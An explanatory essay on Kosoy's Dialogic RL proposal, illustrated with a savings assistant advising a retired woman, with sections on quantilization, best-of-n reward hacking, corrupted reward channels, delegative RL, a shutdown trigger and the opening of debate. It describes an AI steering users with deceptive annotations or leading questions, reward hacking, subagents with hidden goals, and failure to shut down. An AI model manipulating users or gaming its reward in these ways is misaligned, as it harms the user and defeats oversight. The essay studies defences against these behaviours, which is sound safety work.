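Suppose she has given plan A, the savings account and bonds, a score of 60. She would answer 45 to the honest annotation and 80 to the deceptive one. If she accepts the deceptive annotation, the assistant records 80 as the value of the formal expression and buys shares, although by her own scale she expects to do better with bonds. If she notices that the scale has changed, she can reject the annotation, and the assistant must write a better one before she gives a number. She can also accept the honest annotation and answer that she has no idea. Grading would let her mark an annotation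 as roughly right, but Kosoy doesn't specify what the AI should do with a middling grade.

The weak point is that the woman can't check an annotation directly against the formal question, because she can't read the formula. Kosoy introduced annotations for this very reason, since questions about important features of the world are too complex for a user to understand unaided. The woman can only check the annotation against what she already understands, such as the scale she agreed to last week. If a deceptive annotation used all the familiar words correctly but changed how they fitted together, she might not notice. Kosoy's remedy, borrowed from debate, is to have the AI try to refute the annotation in a second text.

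The user should accept any accurate annotation, but an accurate annotation can still steer her answer. The honest annotation reminded the woman of the roof, but it could instead have mentioned the holidays that good returns would pay for. Both versions explain the same formal question, and she would be right to accept either, but she might answer 45 to one and 55 to the other. Kosoy relies on quantilization to address this kind of steering by limiting how hard the AI searches for a question.

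The phrase "if the assistant follows plan B" needs a definition too, because the woman and the assistant could understand it differently. Kosoy treats the choice of the AI's policy as the user's own action, as if the user were programming the AI. For every policy π, the user has an expectation σ(π), a probability distribution over everything the AI would do and observe under that policy. To make the AI judge its options by these expectations, Kosoy adds an imaginary adversary that guesses the AI's policy in advance. The world then behaves as the user expects for the guessed policy, but if the AI departs from that policy, it receives the maximum reward forever. The adversary tries to keep the reward low, so it never guesses wrongly. The assistant therefore has to judge plan B by what the woman expects from an assistant that follows plan B.

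### What the assistant learns from a reply

Kosoy gives no formula for the update, but her AI starts with prior probabilities, so Bayes' rule is the natural choice. Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to be cautious or bold, and that there is a 20% chance that something has corrupted her answers. If her answers are sound, she gives plan B a high score 80% of the time if she is bold and 10% of the time if she is cautious. If they are corrupt, she gives it a high score 90% of the time in either case. When she does give a high score,

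P(bold | high) = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) / [(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9)] = 0.82 / 1.08 ≈ 0.76

An assistant that ignored corruption would arrive at 0.89. The high score also raises the probability of corruption from 20% to 33%, because corrupt answers are more often high. This gives the assistant a reason to wait or ask about something else before it buys anything.

M also describes the question-and-answer process, including how the user responds to the AI's questions. The AI can therefore correct for the effect of a leading question, as a pollster can correct for a known bias in a survey. M treats the woman's values as a fact about the world and her replies as evidence of that fact, which makes the learning uninfluenceable in the sense defined by Armstrong and colleagues. An assistant with an accurate M would gain nothing from asking the question about missed growth,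 because it would discount the reply by the right amount.

If M is inaccurate, the assistant's own questions can mislead it. Suppose it picks the question it expects to learn the most from, but M underestimates how much some wordings influence the woman's replies. Those wordings produce clear, consistent replies, which the assistant mistakes for strong evidence about her. It will then tend to choose the questions whose influence M most underestimates.

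### Building a shared language

The woman could understand the annotation about plan B only because she and the assistant had already agreed on a score. Kosoy expects most questions to depend on such earlier agreements. The AI defines a concept in F and explains it in plain language. Once the user accepts it, both can use it to define more complex concepts. Over time, this builds a correspondence between the formal language and ordinary speech, in effect a new language that the user and the AI share.

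The savings assistant might first define a "bad year" as one in which shares lose more than a fifth of their value, and an "emergency" as an expense the woman can't put off. It could then define her "cushion" as the money she would need to pay for one emergency in a bad year without selling any shares. Later, it could ask how large a cushion she wants, and she would understand the question without hearing about percentages again.

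Mistakes also carry over into later concepts. If each accepted concept has a 2% chance of meaning something different to the user than it does in F, and the errors are independent, a question that depends on thirty concepts has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of containing at least one misunderstanding. The assistant could reduce this risk by testing old concepts on new cases, though each test requires another query.

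Some concepts are hard to define with a formula, and Kosoy allows these to be defined by examples. Suppose the assistant wants to know what the woman means by a "worrying month". It describes months using ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether she had to dip into her savings, and asks her to label twenty of them. Ten such facts allow 1,024 different months. If any rule for "worrying" were possible, her twenty labels would leave the other 1,004 months undecided. If a month had to be worrying exactly when one particular fact was true, there would be only ten possible rules, and a few well-chosen examples would identify the one she meant.

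Kosoy therefore requires that generalisation from examples use a fairly restricted class of functions. She particularly wants to exclude subagents, meaning rules complex enough to contain a goal-seeking program of their own. Some programs would label the twenty months correctly and then label later months in whatever way served another goal. The user couldn't detect this from the examples, because the program's labels would match hers on every one. The drawback of the restriction is that a simple rule may not capture what the user means. If a month worries her only when two or three things go wrong together, no rule based on a single fact will fit her labels.

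Kosoy sees a strong connection between designing annotations and transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. Both require turning something precise and complicated into a true explanation that a person can follow.

### Acting as well as the user's knowledge allows

The dialogue serves a goal that Kosoy calls a subjective regret bound. The AI's regret here is its shortfall from the policy that is best according to the user's own knowledge state, K. K contains what the user believes about the world and about their own values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy π can be written as

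V_γ(π) = (1 − γ) · E_K,π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The AI meets the goal if its regret shrinks to nothing as it gives more weight to the distant future:

max_π V_γ(π) − V_γ(π_AI) → 0 as γ → 1

The AI doesn't start out knowing K, so it has to ask. Suppose the assistant spends its first fifty steps on questions and earns no reward during them, while an assistant that already knew everything the woman knows would earn the full reward from the start. The first assistant loses a fraction 1 − γ⁵⁰ of the second's total discounted reward, which is about 39% when γ is 0.99, 5% when it is 0.999 and 0.5% when it is 0.9999. An assistant that plans far enough ahead therefore loses almost nothing by asking questions first, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

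The user's beliefs include beliefs about what various observations would show. The woman may think a fund charges low fees, but she would change her mind if she read its fee schedule. An assistant that reads the schedule and finds high fees should avoid the fund, because that choice follows from her own beliefs once the fees are known. It doesn't need permission to ignore her first opinion, and it doesn't have to persuade her of anything beforehand.

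But a person can only hold beliefs about things they can think through. If the assistant has to follow the policy the woman believes is best, it might be unable to use any model of the world more detailed than her own, because she can only calculate so much. This would matter a great deal for the systems Kosoy has in mind. In an interview for the series *Guardians of Alignment*, she told Petillo that making an AI safe isn't enough, since a program that does nothing is also safe. She wants systems powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI, and she thinks this takes superhuman skill at modelling the world and making long-term plans.

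Her solution is to let the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user can name but can't carry out. The woman can't simulate a hundred thousand possible histories of the stock market, but she can believe that a certain program does this properly, and that her chance of running out of money is whatever number the program outputs. The assistant runs the program and acts on the result, so it is still acting on her beliefs even though it uses a far more detailed model than she could have produced.

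Kosoy calls this setting Turing reinforcement learning, because it connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. She also describes how the learner could benefit from calculating before it has observed much of the world. Suppose a short program correctly predicts share prices but takes a week to run, and a much longer program gives the same predictions in a second. The learner needs relatively few observations to learn that the short program is right, because simpler hypotheses need less evidence, but it gets each prediction too late to use. It would need very many observations to learn directly that the long program is right. If it uses its idle time to work out that the two programs agree, it can rely on the long program after the few observations that supported the short one.

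This raises the limit on what the AI can do, but the user still has to know which computations to trust. If the woman trusts a simulation that leaves out inflation, an assistant that runs it faithfully will give her a precise but wrong answer. She might instead say she believes whatever the assistant's best model predicts, but then her beliefs no longer provide a check on the assistant.

### Missing and contradictory answers

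Kosoy wants the design to assume as little as possible about the user's competence. Some users will refuse to answer a question or won't know the answer. One way to handle this is to assume that the questions a user can answer are enough. Another is to guarantee less by comparing the AI with an agent that knows only the answers the user could have given. Under the second approach, if the woman can't say how she would feel about a large loss, the assistant counts as successful if it does as well as anyone could without that information.

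When two answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. Suppose the woman has £100,000 and says in March that she could bear to lose £20,000, but in May that she couldn't bear to lose more than 15%. The AI points out that 15% of her savings is £15,000 and asks which limit she meant. Even this question can be leading, because "You told me £20,000, so shall I keep to that?" will probably get a different reply from "Would you like to be on the safe side?"

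Users also change their minds without contradicting themselves, and Kosoy's first rule is to believe later answers over earlier ones. An assistant that follows this rule gives the most weight to the user's latest answer, so a leading question does more damage just before a decision than a month earlier.

Kosoy assumes that a user's beliefs are regular enough for the AI to predict some answers from others, so it doesn't have to ask every question. If the woman has rejected four funds because she couldn't get her money out within a month, the assistant can guess what she would say about a fifth. This saves her time, and a question the assistant never asks can't influence her. But a wrong prediction may go unnoticed for longer than a misleading question, because she never sees the prediction and can't object to it.

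### Irreversible decisions

A user who may still change her mind needs time, but some decisions have deadlines. Suppose the woman has £200,000 and an insurer offers her an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life in exchange for a sum she can't get back. It would pay her £6,000 a year for every £100,000 she hands over. The offer expires on Friday. If the assistant asks for her decision on Monday, she loses four days in which she might change her mind, but if it waits until Saturday, she can no longer accept.

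In Kosoy's commitment mechanism, the AI asks for a committed answer when it must commit itself to an irreversible course of action that depends on that answer, and not much earlier. With the request, the AI describes the Pareto frontier of the possible answers, which are the options where no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The woman could keep all £200,000 accessible and have no guaranteed income, give up £100,000 for £6,000 a year, or give up all of it for £12,000 a year. A second insurer's offer of £5,000 a year for £100,000 isn't on the frontier, because the first insurer pays more for the same amount.

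The woman may still change her mind after Friday. By then the money has been spent, so the AI can't promise the best result overall, but Kosoy still wants it to do the best it can from there. Kosoy borrows a term from game theory, subgame perfection, which means that a strategy remains the best one from every point onward, including points that only a mistake could have led to. If the woman regrets buying the annuity, the AI should plan the rest of her finances around the income she now has.

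This mechanism protects her from having to decide too early. It protects her less from an assistant with a distorted view of the decision, because the frontier depends on what the assistant compares. If it compares only income and the money left over, the options look like those above. If it also includes what her grandson would inherit if she dies next year, the full annuity looks much worse. Omitting the inheritance distorts the comparison without making any figure false. Her answer is also harder to correct than any other, because she can't undo its effects.

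Kosoy's later, revised version needs no separate mechanism. The AI decides whether to wait based on the user's current beliefs about how much their judgement will improve.

### When the user asks the questions

Dialogic RL also lets the user question the AI. This helps users give better answers and keeps them informed of the AI's strategy. The woman asks in plain language, for example "Will I be able to stay in my flat?" The assistant translates this into F and gives her a justification and a refutation of the translation. Quantilization applies here too. If she rejects the translation, she can make the assistant try again. If she accepts it, the assistant answers as well as it can. Some answers may require a formal proof, which the assistant may fail to find.

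The translation step is useful because a question like hers can mean several things. Staying in the flat could mean being able to pay the rent, or being well enough to climb the stairs. An assistant that chose the first meaning without telling her could give an accurate and reassuring answer to a question she hadn't asked. The refutation might be that the translation ignores her health, and she could then reject the translation.

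Kosoy's main worry about this channel is questions about the future. Suppose the woman asks what her life will be like in ten years under plan B, and the assistant responds with a long, detailed description. It might include messages she would receive in that future, some of them written by people or machines that had become very good at selling things. Reading the description today would expose her to the same sales pitches ten years early. Kosoy calls such material an infohazard, which here means information that corrupts the person who receives it. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because an accurate description of a future that contains something harmful will contain it too.

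She suggests two ways to deal with this, the first of which is to limit answers to small amounts of data. A yes-or-no answer has only two possible messages, which leaves little room for anything harmful. A thousand characters drawn from 26 letters and a space allow 27¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages, some of which may be very persuasive. The limit has to apply to the whole conversation, because twenty yes-or-no answers together allow more than a million combinations. It also doesn't rule out the accurate sentence about one excellent decade for shares, because that sentence is short.

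Her other suggestion is to shape the AI's prior so that it can recognise the danger itself. The AI could then refuse to answer, or give a censored answer and say that it has left out something that may be harmful, so that the answer doesn't falsely seem complete. But the woman couldn't tell whether the missing part was really dangerous. An assistant with a mistaken idea of what corrupts people might withhold an ordinary warning about share prices because such warnings tend to change users' minds.

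### The shutdown question

All of these steps depend on assumptions that designers build into the AI's prior, including assumptions about what corrupts people and how people behave when they answer. In case those assumptions are wrong, Kosoy added a "universe W" to the prior and gave it a small probability. W roughly means that all the AI's assumptions are wrong and it must shut down immediately. In W, shutting down is worth far more than any other action.

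The AI may ask the user whether W is true without annotating the question, the only one for which this is allowed, because the prior assumes that the user understands it perfectly. The AI must shut down as soon as it gives more than a threshold probability to the user answering "yes" if asked at any uncorrupt point in the future. If the savings assistant predicts that the woman would confirm W next year, once she had seen what it had done, it shuts down now.

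The threshold depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of such a "yes", which the AI treats as confirmation of W. If shutting down gains an amount G when W is true and loses an amount L when it isn't, the AI should shut down when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L)

With G 99 times as large as L, the threshold is 1%. This may be impractical, because the rule covers the user's whole future. If the woman has a 0.1% chance each year of saying "yes" while uncorrupted, she has about a 3% chance of doing so at least once in thirty years, so the assistant would shut down on its first day. A designer could avoid this by raising the threshold, but the assistant would then ignore more real warnings.

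Kosoy also wants corrupt futures to favour shutdown. Otherwise, an AI that came to believe most futures were corrupt could disregard every "yes" it predicted in them. The probability of W should rise, too, when the AI detects a striking pattern that its built-in assumptions can't explain, so that it shuts down even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Kosoy acknowledges that this precaution doesn't help if the user would confirm W only after a catastrophe, such as the AI releasing harmful subagents into the world. Predicting the user's answer could help in principle, but only if the AI foresees the catastrophe, and an AI whose assumptions are all wrong is poorly equipped to do that. She would prefer an instruction to undo everything and then shut down, but specifying what counts as undoing is itself a hard problem. She describes the shutdown question as a way to harden a system that should already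 be close to safe.

### A sketch without a proof or a working system

Dialogic RL exists as informal notes and the talk at the AI Safety Discussion Days, where Kosoy also compared it with "prosaic alignment", an approach that works with existing machine-learning methods. Her first account, which she called preliminary, contains no complete definition of F, no algorithm for writing annotations and no measurement of how often people would accept a deceptive one. The design has no known implementation, and no proof covers all of it. The finished design would have to meet the subjective regret bound, but nobody has shown that it does.

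A commenter remarked that the design had many parts and might benefit from a proof that it answered some simpler formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure such a proof was possible, but she could trace most of the parts to assumptions about the user. The commitment mechanism, for example, is there because people have limited access to their own beliefs and values. Quantilization, refutations and censored answers are there because a small fraction of possible inputs can manipulate a person. The memory experiment, in which a few ordinary-looking questions distorted people's answers, gives some reason to doubt that the fraction is small.

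*More Precise Regret Bound for DRL* concerns delegative reinforcement learning, a different design with a similar name, in which an AI can leave decisions to a human adviser. It proves a limit on regret that depends on the number of hypotheses the AI considers, how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, and how often the adviser takes the best action. The result shows that an AI can learn safely from a person under certain conditions, but it does not cover formal questions, annotations or a user who misunderstands them.

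Kosoy's research has since moved in other directions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of her research programme, proposes Physicalist Superimitation, another hypothetical scheme for learning and acting on a user's values. According to a later comment on the overview, the programme still has more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

The closest existing system comes from a different line of work. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a language model that guides users through conversations in which they criticise an agent's behaviour and construct their preferences. The system then learns a separate reward model for each person from the dialogue, so that minority views aren't lost in an average. This shows that a system can learn an individual's values through conversation, though it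 doesn't use Kosoy's formal questions. The aims also differ slightly, since Kosoy's AI tries to find out what the user already knows and values, while Blair and colleagues expect preferences to take shape during the conversation. If the woman has never settled how much risk she will accept, their description may fit her better, and the assistant's questions would then help to form the preference it is trying to learn.

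## Limiting how hard the AI searches for a question

Because an accurate annotation can still steer the user's answer, Kosoy also limits how hard the AI searches for a question. This assumes that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one, where optimisation means searching through candidates for one that scores well. Suppose one in fifty of the questions a financial adviser might ask would tell the savings assistant something it needs to know, and one in a million would corrupt the retired woman's judgement. The assistant would need to search about fifty questions to find a useful one, but about a million to find a corrupting one. If it stops searching early enough, it should find plenty of useful questions and almost never a corrupting one.

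### Choosing at random from the best questions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a precise way of stopping the search early. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes how a quantilizer chooses. The agent starts with a base distribution, D, a trusted source of options. These could be the things a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. The agent ranks the options by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, φ.

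For the savings assistant, D could be the questions a careful financial adviser might ask, and the score could be how much the assistant expects to learn from the reply. With φ = 0.01, the assistant could draw 10,000 questions from D, rank them by score, and ask one picked at random from the top 100.

The protection comes from a simple limit on how far the agent can depart from D. Options outside the top fraction have no chance of being picked. Those inside it had a total probability of φ under D, so dividing each of their probabilities by φ makes them add up to 1. The quantilizer's probability of asking any question q is therefore at most D(q)/φ. If the corrupting questions make up a share ε of the base distribution, adding up their probabilities gives

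P(corrupting question) ≤ Σ D(q)/φ = ε/φ

where the sum runs over the corrupting questions. The designer doesn't need to know which questions these are or how the assistant scores them. In the worst case, all of them are in the top fraction and the risk is exactly ε/φ.

In the example, ε is one in a million and φ is 0.01, so the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per question. The 10,000 draws contain 0.01 corrupting questions on average, and if such a question ranks first, the assistant picks it one time in a hundred. Over 1,000 questions, the risks add up to at most 10%.

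The assistant loses little by choosing at random from the best 1% of questions, provided its score ranks useful questions highly. One question in fifty is useful, so nearly all of that 1% can be useful. Raising φ to 0.02 would halve the risk with almost no loss of usefulness. If a share u of the base distribution is useful, the designer can set φ to u, and the risk per question is then at most ε/u. Kosoy's assumption therefore amounts to ε being much smaller than u.

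An assistant that searched all of D for the best-scoring question would have no such protection. If a corrupting question scored highest, the assistant would ask it every time, however rare it was in D. Such a question could easily score highest when the assistant underestimates its influence on the woman.

The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes. MIRI reports that Taylor showed the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution when φ is 0.1, and at most 100 times when φ is 0.01. She also proved that no other method does better under the same limit. The online essay *when to use quantilization* explains this result by imagining an adversary who can put all the hidden harm on any option that a method makes far more likely than it was in the base distribution. Subtracting a penalty for unusual options doesn't solve the problem, because the agent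 usually still settles on one option.

These results assume that the score can leave out harms but not benefits. According to *when to use quantilization*, if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only plain imitation of D has a guarantee. Suppose the adviser sometimes asks the woman about inflation, which alarms her, and sometimes about her grandson, which calms her. Asking about her grandson reveals little about her finances, so the assistant ranks that question low and never asks it. The adviser's conversations may do no harm on average, but the assistant keeps the alarming questions without the calming ones that offset them.

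### Picking the best of a few drafts

Developers of language models more often use best-of-n sampling, which means sending the highest-scoring of n drafts. The assistant can send a corrupting question only if there is at least one among its n drafts, so

P(corrupting question) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

With 100 drafts and ε at one in a million, the risk is again at most 1 in 10,000. Taking the best of a small, fixed number of drafts is therefore much safer than searching the whole distribution for the best question.

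Neither bound helps against influence that is common in the base distribution. If 10% of the drafts are leading questions, nε is 1.6 for 16 drafts, and ε/φ is 10 for φ = 0.01. Both bounds exceed 1, so neither limits the probability of asking a leading question. If the leading questions score highest, a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% will ask only leading questions. The method can protect the woman from a rare question that would overwhelm her judgement, but not from the ordinary question about missed growth.

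*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which the score from an imperfect reward model kept rising as the number of drafts increased, while the true reward first rose and then collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without the quality that the score is supposed to measure. The paper shows that the true reward has at most one peak, so designers can look for the point where further selection starts to do harm. Finding that point requires some measurements of the true reward, perhaps from a more powerful model acting as a judge. For the savings assistant, the true reward would depend on what the woman wants, which the assistant doesn't know and is asking questions to find out.

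Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a draft at random but favours those with higher scores, so that one overrated draft doesn't always win. This is close to quantilization, though it can still pick a low-scoring draft. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. With 75 candidates, the better soft settings added about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting, where the scores had little effect on the choice, lost most of that gain.

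*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) limits the score instead of the selection. It lowers the scores of responses that look atypical for the model, since the reward model may be accurate only on typical ones, and then picks the highest-scoring response. The paper tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method would do little to stop the question about missed growth, which looks entirely typical. These experiments also involve picking mathematical answers or physical actions rather than questions for a person, so none of them measures how often a selected question would distort a reply.

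### When the reward itself is corrupt

The savings assistant's score may be wrong because of what the assistant has already done to the woman. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each, but in some states the reward it sees is false. The paper's example is a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

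The problem has no solution without some assumption about where corruption can occur. The researchers prove that, without one, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret. They therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also assume that good states are common and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

Even under these assumptions, an agent can fail badly when it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. It may conclude that a certain observed reward is the best sign of a good state, then go to a corrupt state that shows that reward. Dialogic RL could fail in the same way because it also treats the user's replies as evidence, so it needs some way to tell which replies to distrust.

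Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that visits every state, chooses at random among those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays in the one it chose. Let ε be the share of corrupt states, and set the threshold at 1 − √ε. By assumption, at least a share √ε of the states have a true reward this high, so the chance of choosing a corrupt state is at most ε/√ε = √ε. The agent therefore gets a reward of at least 1 − √ε with probability at least 1 − √ε, and its average regret is at most

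1 − (1 − √ε)²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation is the same as for questions, with φ equal to √ε.

An experiment compared the quantilizing agent with an ordinary learning agent on a small grid. Some goal tiles were worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The ordinary agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, so its observed reward averaged 0.924 while its true reward was 0.009. The quantilizing agent's observed reward was about the same, but its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there.

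The paper's other remedy is to learn about each state from several others. If at most q states are corrupt, reports from more than 2q states are enough, because most of the reports must be right. For example, the assistant could ask the woman about plan B in five separate conversations. If at most two were corrupt, the majority would give her real opinion. But the false memories in the experiment by Chan and colleagues lasted at least a week, so one misleading question could corrupt all the later conversations.

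The quantilizing agent has a similar problem with people, because it visits every state before it chooses one. A robot that enters the shower can step back out, but an assistant that tried every question once might do lasting damage before it started to be careful.

### Handing a choice to an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) deals with mistakes that an agent can't undo. Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 every time and another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it can't find out safely by itself.

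Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. It takes each action in the plan only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the adviser choose and updates its beliefs based on the choice. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

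This is safe because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap. Any action the adviser might take is therefore safe, so the agent can go wrong only if it has dropped the true hypothesis, which rarely happens. She also assumes that the adviser has at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. Otherwise, the agent might never learn that a useful action was safe.

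Under these assumptions, she proves a bound on the agent's regret, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, that is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. The number of decisions handed to the adviser grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). When the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound halves and the agent hands about twice as many decisions to the adviser. A hundred times as many hypotheses would make the bound more than a thousand times larger. The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

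Applied to questions, this would mean the savings assistant asks the woman something only if it is sure her human adviser might ask it. Otherwise, it would let the adviser choose the question and learn from that choice. This guarantee can be stronger than the quantilizer's, because it doesn't weaken as the number of questions grows. But it holds only if there is no chance the adviser would ask a corrupting question, and a tired or careless person may ask almost anything.

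Kosoy has extended the proof to cover corruption. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the theory, corruption includes manipulating the human adviser, sabotaging the channel between adviser and AI, and replacing the adviser with someone else. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the adviser and the reward are both unreliable in corrupt states, but an uncorrupted adviser avoids those states. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) explains that, under certain assumptions, the agent's reward and source of advice are then never tampered with. Kosoy calls the requirement on the adviser unrealistic because it assumes that people can already avoid every catastrophe. She has since analysed a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the adviser couldn't prevent alone.

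She has also suggested combining delegation with quantilization. The adviser would provide the base distribution, which the agent would learn over time. The adviser could then make fatal mistakes at some low rate, but the agent would no longer match the best possible policy, and its regret bound would include a term proportional to that rate.

### Questions that add up

An assistant that follows the 1-in-10,000 limit has at most a 10% chance of asking at least one corrupting question over 1,000 questions. Over 10,000 questions, this bound rises to 100%, though the actual chance would be about 63% if the risks were independent and as high as the limit allows. If a million users each answer 1,000 questions, the limit allows up to 100,000 corrupting questions on average.

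Kosoy has posed an open mathematical problem that simplifies Dialogic RL but includes this risk. A question is "good" if the user can answer it, "bad" if the user can't, and "ugly" if asking it ends the game with no reward. The agent has to do nearly as well as if it knew the user's beliefs, while asking few questions. If each question has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being ugly, the agent should ask another only if it expects the answer to improve its result by more than about 0.01%.

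This calculation treats each question as either safe or corrupting, but several questions that are harmless on their own can do damage together. The assistant might follow its question about past grocery prices with one about whether the woman's pension has kept up, and then ask about missed growth. It could also use one innocent question to find out whether fear or flattery works better on her, and choose the next question accordingly.

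The quantilizer's bound becomes much weaker when the harm depends on the whole sequence of questions. Each choice can make a question up to 1/φ times as likely as it was in D, so k choices can make a particular sequence up to (1/φ)ᵏ times as likely. With φ = 0.01, a sequence of three questions can become a million times as likely. If one in a million of the adviser's three-question conversations would corrupt the woman, the bound allows the quantilizer to corrupt her every time. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

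The assistant could instead quantilize over whole plans for a conversation. The factor then stays at 100 however many questions there are, but the assistant has to spread its selection across all of them. Over thirty questions, this is like choosing each one from the best 86% (0.86³⁰ is about 0.01), so the assistant would ask much the same questions as the adviser.

Kosoy worked out a less drastic version for Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. A reference policy, σ, takes the place of the base distribution. She assumes that states can carry hidden penalties, and that the average penalty under σ is limited. The best policy, π, against the worst arrangement of penalties maximises

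E_π[R] − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

where R is the visible reward, Z_π(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, and η is how much the hidden penalties matter. Suppose the adviser's conversations leave the woman alarmed about inflation 1% of the time. A plan that leaves her alarmed 20% of the time makes that state 20 times as common, so the assistant subtracts at least 20η from the plan's value. Nobody has to decide in advance whether alarm is harmful.

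Kosoy's algorithm finds the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the penalties depend only on the current state, so if the harm comes from a particular sequence of questions, the state has to record the whole sequence. With 100 possible questions and ten turns, there are 100¹⁰ sequences, far too many to list.

### Using the user's own estimate of the danger

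In a later proposal, Kosoy gets the limit on ε from the user. The AI maximises expected utility under a "Hippocratic" constraint, which roughly means that it must not leave users worse off in expectation than if they had carried on without it. Kosoy uses quantilization to prove that some policy can meet this constraint and still improve on what the user would do. The base distribution is the user's own behaviour over a short period, and the AI ranks courses of action by the probability of eventual success that the user would estimate at the end of that period.

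These reports could become corrupt, so the AI also needs to know how likely corruption is if the user acts alone. Kosoy bounds this probability using the user's reported chance of failure in the short term. In her setting, the main danger is a malign AI, which she assumes isn't imminent.

Suppose the woman plans her finances for a month, and she estimates a 0.1% chance that something will go badly wrong in that time, including anything that would corrupt her. Across all the things she might do, she would report an average 50% chance of never running out of money. For the best tenth of them, the average would be 70%. If the assistant picks at random from that tenth (φ = 0.1), the chance of corruption is at most 0.1%/0.1 = 1%. Her chance of success would then be at least 69%, even if every corrupt case ended in failure, provided that her uncorrupted estimates are accurate. With φ = 0.001, the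 bound on corruption would be 100% and there would be no guarantee. The assistant can therefore use her estimates to choose a φ that improves her prospects.

This avoids having to measure ε directly, but the guarantee depends on how accurately she estimates the danger. If the real chance of corruption is 1% instead of 0.1%, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. Asking for the estimate is also a query, so the assistant could distort her answer with a leading question. The period also needs to be short, because a person can't honestly report a negligible chance of something going wrong over ten years.

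### Whether corrupting questions are rare enough

All the bounds based on quantilization need a trustworthy base distribution. The obvious source is questions that people have asked, but some of those are deliberately leading. For example, conversations between advisers and clients would include advisers on commission, whose questions may steer clients towards whatever pays best. A language model trained on these conversations would reproduce such questions, and it might also give some probability to questions that no person would ask. The bound then applies to the model's share of corrupting questions, which may be higher than that of the people it imitates.

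A question may also be safe when a person asks it but not when an AI does. The woman might dismiss a remark about inflation from an adviser she knows works on commission, but take it seriously from an assistant she believes has no stake in the answer.

Measuring ε directly would be very hard. To be 95% confident that fewer than one question in a million is corrupting, researchers would have to test about three million and find none. If they tested 200 and found none, they could conclude only that ε was below about 1.5%, and with φ = 0.01 the quantilizer's bound would still be above 100%. They would also have to recognise corruption, which may take as much skill as producing it.

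Making φ larger reduces the risk, but it also limits what the assistant can find out. One objection to quantilizers is that they are little better than a perfect optimiser limited to options with very short descriptions. Choosing the best 1% takes less selection than seven yes-or-no decisions, which can narrow 128 options to one. That may be enough to find a sensible question about the roof, but perhaps not a clear explanation of a formal question that depends on thirty earlier definitions.

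If only one text in a billion from the base distribution explained such a question properly, the assistant would need a φ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. With ε at one in a million, ε/φ would be 1,000, so corrupting texts could fill the entire top fraction. When a commenter pointed out that drawing on the user's own behaviour restricts the AI to things the user might do, Kosoy agreed and described this as a tradeoff for safety. She added that better strategies might exist, for example if the AI could rely on the user being roughly rational. In Dialogic RL, the shared language could also make the tradeoff less severe, because each concept the woman accepts makes the next explanation shorter and easier to find.

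## Debate: using an opponent to expose a misleading answer

Quantilization protects the retired woman from texts that are rare in the base distribution, but one-sided explanations are common there. Debate addresses these explanations without limiting the savings assistant's search. If the assistant can search for the most persuasive case for shares, an equally capable system can search for what that case leaves out.

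### The debate game

In the basic game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and then a judge decides who won. The judge could be told to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

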